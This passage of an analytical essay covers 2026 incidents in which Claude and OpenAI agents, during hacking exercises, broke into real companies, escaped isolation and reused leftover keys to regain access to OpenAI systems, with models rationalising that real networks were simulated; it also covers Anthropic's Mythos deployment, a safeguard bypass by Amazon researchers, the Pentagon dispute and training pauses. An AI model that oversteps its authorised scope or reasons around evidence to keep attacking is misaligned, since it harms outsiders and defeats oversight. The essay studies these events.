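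Anthropic examined the incidents in more detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

| Claude model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database | The most worrying case. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real |
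| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | It carried on in most re-runs, so the stop may have been luck |
| An early Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Apparently no worse than the others, but Anthropic had studied it less |

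In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their notes that the internet was a simulation. By September it thought it had trusted those notes too much. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, after changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had shown "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

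Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It also ran a wider search of about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but its findings are more credible because they are more critical of the models than its first account was. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

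Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. That is probably true of these four incidents, in which the models were accidentally given a connection. The explanation is less reassuring about testing in general, because OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and they got out.

The incidents also complicate the argument that ignorance is worse than testing. The tests revealed behaviour that Anthropic's earlier checks had missed. But Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. The tests were probably more dangerous to the attacked organisations, which had not agreed to take part, than ordinary use of the same models would have been.

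### Use without a decision to use

A stored weapon does nothing until someone fires it, steals it or has an accident with it. The testers at OpenAI and Anthropic had ordered break-ins only against practice targets, but the models went on to attack real ones. This resembles an accident, because the companies did not want the harm. It also resembles a subordinate interpreting orders loosely, because the models took many steps towards a goal they had been given. Unlike the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk and drifted on the wind, OpenAI's agents looked for a way out and found another route when one closed.

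Soldiers can be reckless too, but other people may restrain them, as a colleague seems to have done by calming the captain of the submarine B-59. The agents on the message board were nearly all copies of the same model, and messages from other agents drew them into the attack.

Human decisions still mattered, since people chose to switch off the safeguards, run thousands of agents at once and restart the test. But none of them decided to attack Hugging Face. None of the usual reasons for using a weapon applied either, as there was no enemy or crisis and OpenAI had nothing to gain. The attack still fits the definition of pressure to use, because having the capability and running it made harm more likely than the company's aims alone would have. The attack did not depend on any group that wanted the capability used.

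AI models differ from nuclear weapons mainly in how ready they are for use. An army can make a nuclear shell safer by locking it in a depot far from the front, and many owners have kept weapons that way for decades. A company can lock up a model's weights too, but it cannot learn what the model can do without running it, and a realistic test of hacking gives the model tools and removes its safeguards. The claim that readiness makes use more likely is hard to test for nuclear weapons because crises have been so few. The incidents of 2026 support it much more directly for AI models.

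OpenAI's later response bears on whether companies give up such capabilities. It began disabling ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. This was a real restriction and came within days, but OpenAI encrypted the weights and moved them to restricted storage, and did not say that it had deleted them. Investigators may need them as evidence. The company had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had been shut down, but it then found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

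On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store during the tests. Nobody had kept this material on purpose, but the agents used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's own systems. Other reuse was deliberate and helped the investigation. The classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with METR's work on the records, so OpenAI let the investigators use the model without classifiers and also gave them a version with its other restrictions removed.

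Anthropic responded by publishing the full record of Mythos 5's attack for other researchers to study, and by building simulated exercises that recreate parts of the incidents, including one with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent, but only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is unclear what they would do on a real network. A test on the live internet would be more informative but could harm outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

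## From restricted AI model to deployed one: the case of Claude Mythos

Companies decide who may use a finished model, whereas nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic decided that their models should attack real companies in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's decisions about Claude Mythos left an unusually full public record. On 7 April 2026, the company announced the model but said it would not offer it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

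Deployment means making a model available to real users, inside or outside the company that made it. This differs from using the model's dangerous capability, because selling access to a model does not itself break into anyone's computer. But wider deployment gives more people the chance to break into computers, including some whom the company would never have chosen as users.

### A model for selected defenders

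Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the common video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

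Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

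The size of the leap is less certain, since a company that sells AI gains from a reputation for having the most capable model. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If that is right, a rival following the trend would have caught up around November whatever Anthropic did. The restriction could give defenders a head start of some months, but it could not keep the ability from others for long.

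Anthropic did not intend to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone, but from the start its "eventual goal" was to let customers use models of that class at scale, once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a weaker model. A wide release later in the year was therefore consistent with its original aims and is not by itself evidence of pressure, though the speed of the release might be.

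### The Pentagon dispute

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it was already fighting the Department of Defense in court. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had signed a strategy under which moving too slowly on AI was a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. The department wanted to use Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted limits on their use.

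*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an August New York Times article that ran under this title in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Pentagon officials said that Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions. By February only two restrictions were left. Anthropic would not supply the military without assurances that it would not use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its products.

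A commentary in Fortune (2026) defended Hegseth's side, arguing that a few private firms should not have "effective veto power" over how the country uses such an important technology. The comparison with Raytheon understates this worry, because an AI company, unlike a missile maker, can keep changing its product after the sale. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

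The ban penalized Anthropic for holding back, and it did little to limit what the military could do. By August the Pentagon had replaced Claude with other companies' models in nearly all the systems that had used it. An official said the department had recently begun using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A supplier's limits barely constrain a customer who can switch to another supplier, unless the first offers something the others lack.

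### The agency that kept its access

On 19 April, Axios reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that the National Security Agency (NSA) had Mythos, although the agency belongs to the department that had banned Anthropic. Two sources confirmed this, and one said that others in the department were using the model too. Axios could not establish what the agency did with it, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

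In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive work and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, a summary of that report, adds that the agency could use the model to break into networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

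In an August New York Times article, current and former officials said that the agency was testing whether Mythos could hack into "highly protected foreign networks" and was looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. They described the access as "experimental". The article does not establish that anyone used Mythos to break into any of these networks. Three news organisations reported on the agency's access over four months, so it is hard to doubt that the agency had the model. The evidence for offensive work is weaker because it comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted the agency to keep Mythos.

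Even if the agency did break in somewhere, this would be weak evidence that possession changed what it wanted. The NSA had been hacking foreign networks for decades, had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and wanted Mythos for the same work. Anthropic's role is more interesting because it had introduced the model as a tool for defenders and then reportedly helped an agency attack with it. But it had told the public in April that it was discussing the model's offensive abilities with American officials, and the two uses it had refused the Pentagon did not include foreign espionage.

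The pressure to keep a capability is much easier to see here. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to stand by, though a Pentagon official called this temporary. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. A recently departed official said that giving the model up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The Army's germ warfare scientists had no such allies in 1969. The Pentagon got rid of the AI models it could replace but made an exception for Mythos.

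Military planning for such models had also begun. Novotny, the AI officer at Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, is responsible for bringing AI into both attack and defence. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny says that existing military rules, rather than new ones for AI, cover the danger of hitting civilian sites such as hospitals. Those rules depend on the attacker being able to tell one target from another. The Claude model that attacked a real company because the company's name resembled a fictional one could not reliably do that.

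By late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency had taken a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models. Its testers can warn the government about a dangerous ability, but the agency may also want to use that ability.

### Release, withdrawal and return

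On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for its selected partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. In the launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that releasing such a capable model carried risks.

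Fable 5's main protection against hacking is a set of classifiers, and a weaker model answers the requests they block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In the month before the launch, the company had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem. Customers disliked some of the results. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that within two days, criticism had made the company change course on quietly downgrading certain requests.

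On 12 June the government put export controls on both models. The order barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

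The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that agencies in the same department had tested and approved Fable 5 a few days before its release.

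Anthropic replied that the discovery was minor. It gave the same task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all of them could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness. It argued that by that standard no leading company could release a new model. The comparison with other models is a good answer to the charge that this trick was dangerous. It is less reassuring about tricks nobody has found yet, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

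Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which suggests the government cared at least as much about who had the model as about what it could do. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". As part of it, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing time.

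### Revenue, rivals, defenders and the state

Revenue was the plainest of several pressures on Anthropic to deploy more widely. A restricted model can earn money from a few hundred organisations at most, while a general release reaches everyone who pays for Claude. Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it released Fable 5. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed the papers days before publishing a call for AI companies to slow down. This evidence is circumstantial, as no public document shows that investors influenced the release date. A company about to list its shares also has a strong reason to avoid a disaster.

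Anthropic's rivals were close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead that short loses its value whether or not the company sells anything in the meantime, much as a secret software flaw loses its value once someone else finds it. Rivals also make a release easier to defend. Anthropic could say in June that other models could do everything Fable 5 had done, and each company can say the same about the next model. The government's reviews of new models do not cover open models, which users can alter as they like and many of which come from China.

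Defenders wanted Mythos for a different reason. The ability that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets the software's maker repair it. Access had grown from about 50 organisations to 150 in 15 countries before Anthropic cut it off in June, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* puts the later figure at several hundred. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the cutoff caused frustration across the security and technology industries. In October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks.

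There was a good argument for each of these steps, since any organisation left out stays exposed. But each step also added people who could misuse the model. Suppose each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 14 per cent with 150 and 26 per cent with 300. Unlike an army whose shells have been stolen, Anthropic can limit the damage by cutting off the account.

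The US government pushed both for and against the use of Mythos. A government that wants a capability for itself may also want to keep it from everyone else. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal agencies were demanding Mythos by 10 June, while the White House gave them no guidance on using it. Two days later the Commerce Department took the models away. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 24 June even parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5 because of White House limits.

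Revenue, competition and the defenders' need all favoured wider access in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most. Anthropic might have released Fable 5 on 9 June for revenue alone. Comparing Mythos with a similar model that stayed restricted would help, and one candidate is Anthropic's internal "Model 2". Anthropic disclosed this model, apparently stronger than Mythos 5, in August and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

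Model 2 is a poor comparison, however. Anthropic says it trains many experimental versions that it never means to sell, so it may never have been tempted to release this one. Its staff also used Model 2 heavily to write code and produce data, which is deployment inside the company. The public knows about the model only because Anthropic chose to describe it. Models that companies hold back without announcing them leave no public record, so the known cases probably make release look more likely than it is.

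### Whether the hacking ability drove the release

One could accept all of this and still deny that a dangerous capability created any of the pressure. Nobody built Mythos as a weapon, and Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general strength in programming and reasoning, which is what most customers pay for. On this view, the company was under ordinary commercial pressure to sell a useful product, and the dangerous ability came with it.

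One way to test this objection is to ask which pressures would remain if the model lost its hacking ability but was otherwise unchanged.

| Pressure | Where it came from | Would it remain if the model could not hack? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Investors and ordinary customers | Yes |
| Close rivals | American and Chinese AI companies | Yes |
| Defenders' need | Organisations repairing their own software | Mostly not |
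| State demand | The NSA and Cyber Command, and civilian agencies | Not for attacks, but yes for ordinary work |

The objection holds for the general release. Anthropic spent staff time and annoyed customers to keep Fable 5's users away from the model's hacking ability. It says it accepted that some harmless requests would be blocked by mistake so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. The company would have had no reason to do this if the hacking ability had been the attraction. The objection doesn't hold for the NSA, which wanted Mythos for its hacking ability.

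Far fewer people want access to a weapon with no civilian use than to a general-purpose AI model. The United States could close its germ weapons plant without taking anything away from the public, and officers were glad to be rid of nuclear artillery. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has compared the capabilities of AI to "digital nuclear weapons", but only governments have held nuclear weapons, and the public can't buy them. To lock Mythos away completely, Anthropic would have had to give up the model's programming and research abilities as well. Hundreds of millions of people who had no wish to hack anyone therefore gave the company a reason to deploy a model that could. The objection explains where much of the pressure came from, but it doesn't make that pressure any weaker.

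Chlorine, which Syria kept using as a weapon after it gave up its declared stockpile, is a closer comparison than sarin because it also has ordinary uses. But a chlorine manufacturer cannot check what each customer intends, whereas Anthropic can sell the programming ability, try to block the hacking with filters, and improve those filters within weeks when someone gets round them. How dangerous the product is therefore depends on how good the filters are.

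### Pauses and delays

In the second half of 2026, the leading companies slowed down. In August, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after the summer's test incidents. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set conditions before returning to product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that neither company was stopping.

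Amodei announced further steps on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the field before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei also listed pausing model launches among the company's voluntary safety practices.

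Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, calculated that delaying the training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Other research at the company continues during those weeks, so most progress would not be delayed. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four.

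These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. They also measure only how long the dangerous capabilities take to arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to make its weights harder to steal and its model better behaved, and better security would be worth having even if the model arrived on the same day.

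Amodei and his critics disagree more about whether a company can stop than about the value of six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz answers that other companies race because Anthropic does, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

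Nixon did not need such an agreement to renounce biological weapons, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to serve the same purpose. Anthropic has no comparable substitute for its best models. Delaying a model that nobody has yet is easier for the company than taking one back from customers, which none of the autumn's measures did. Even the training delay risked disappointing new investors, who had good reason to want the next model soon, because Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to extend the delay.
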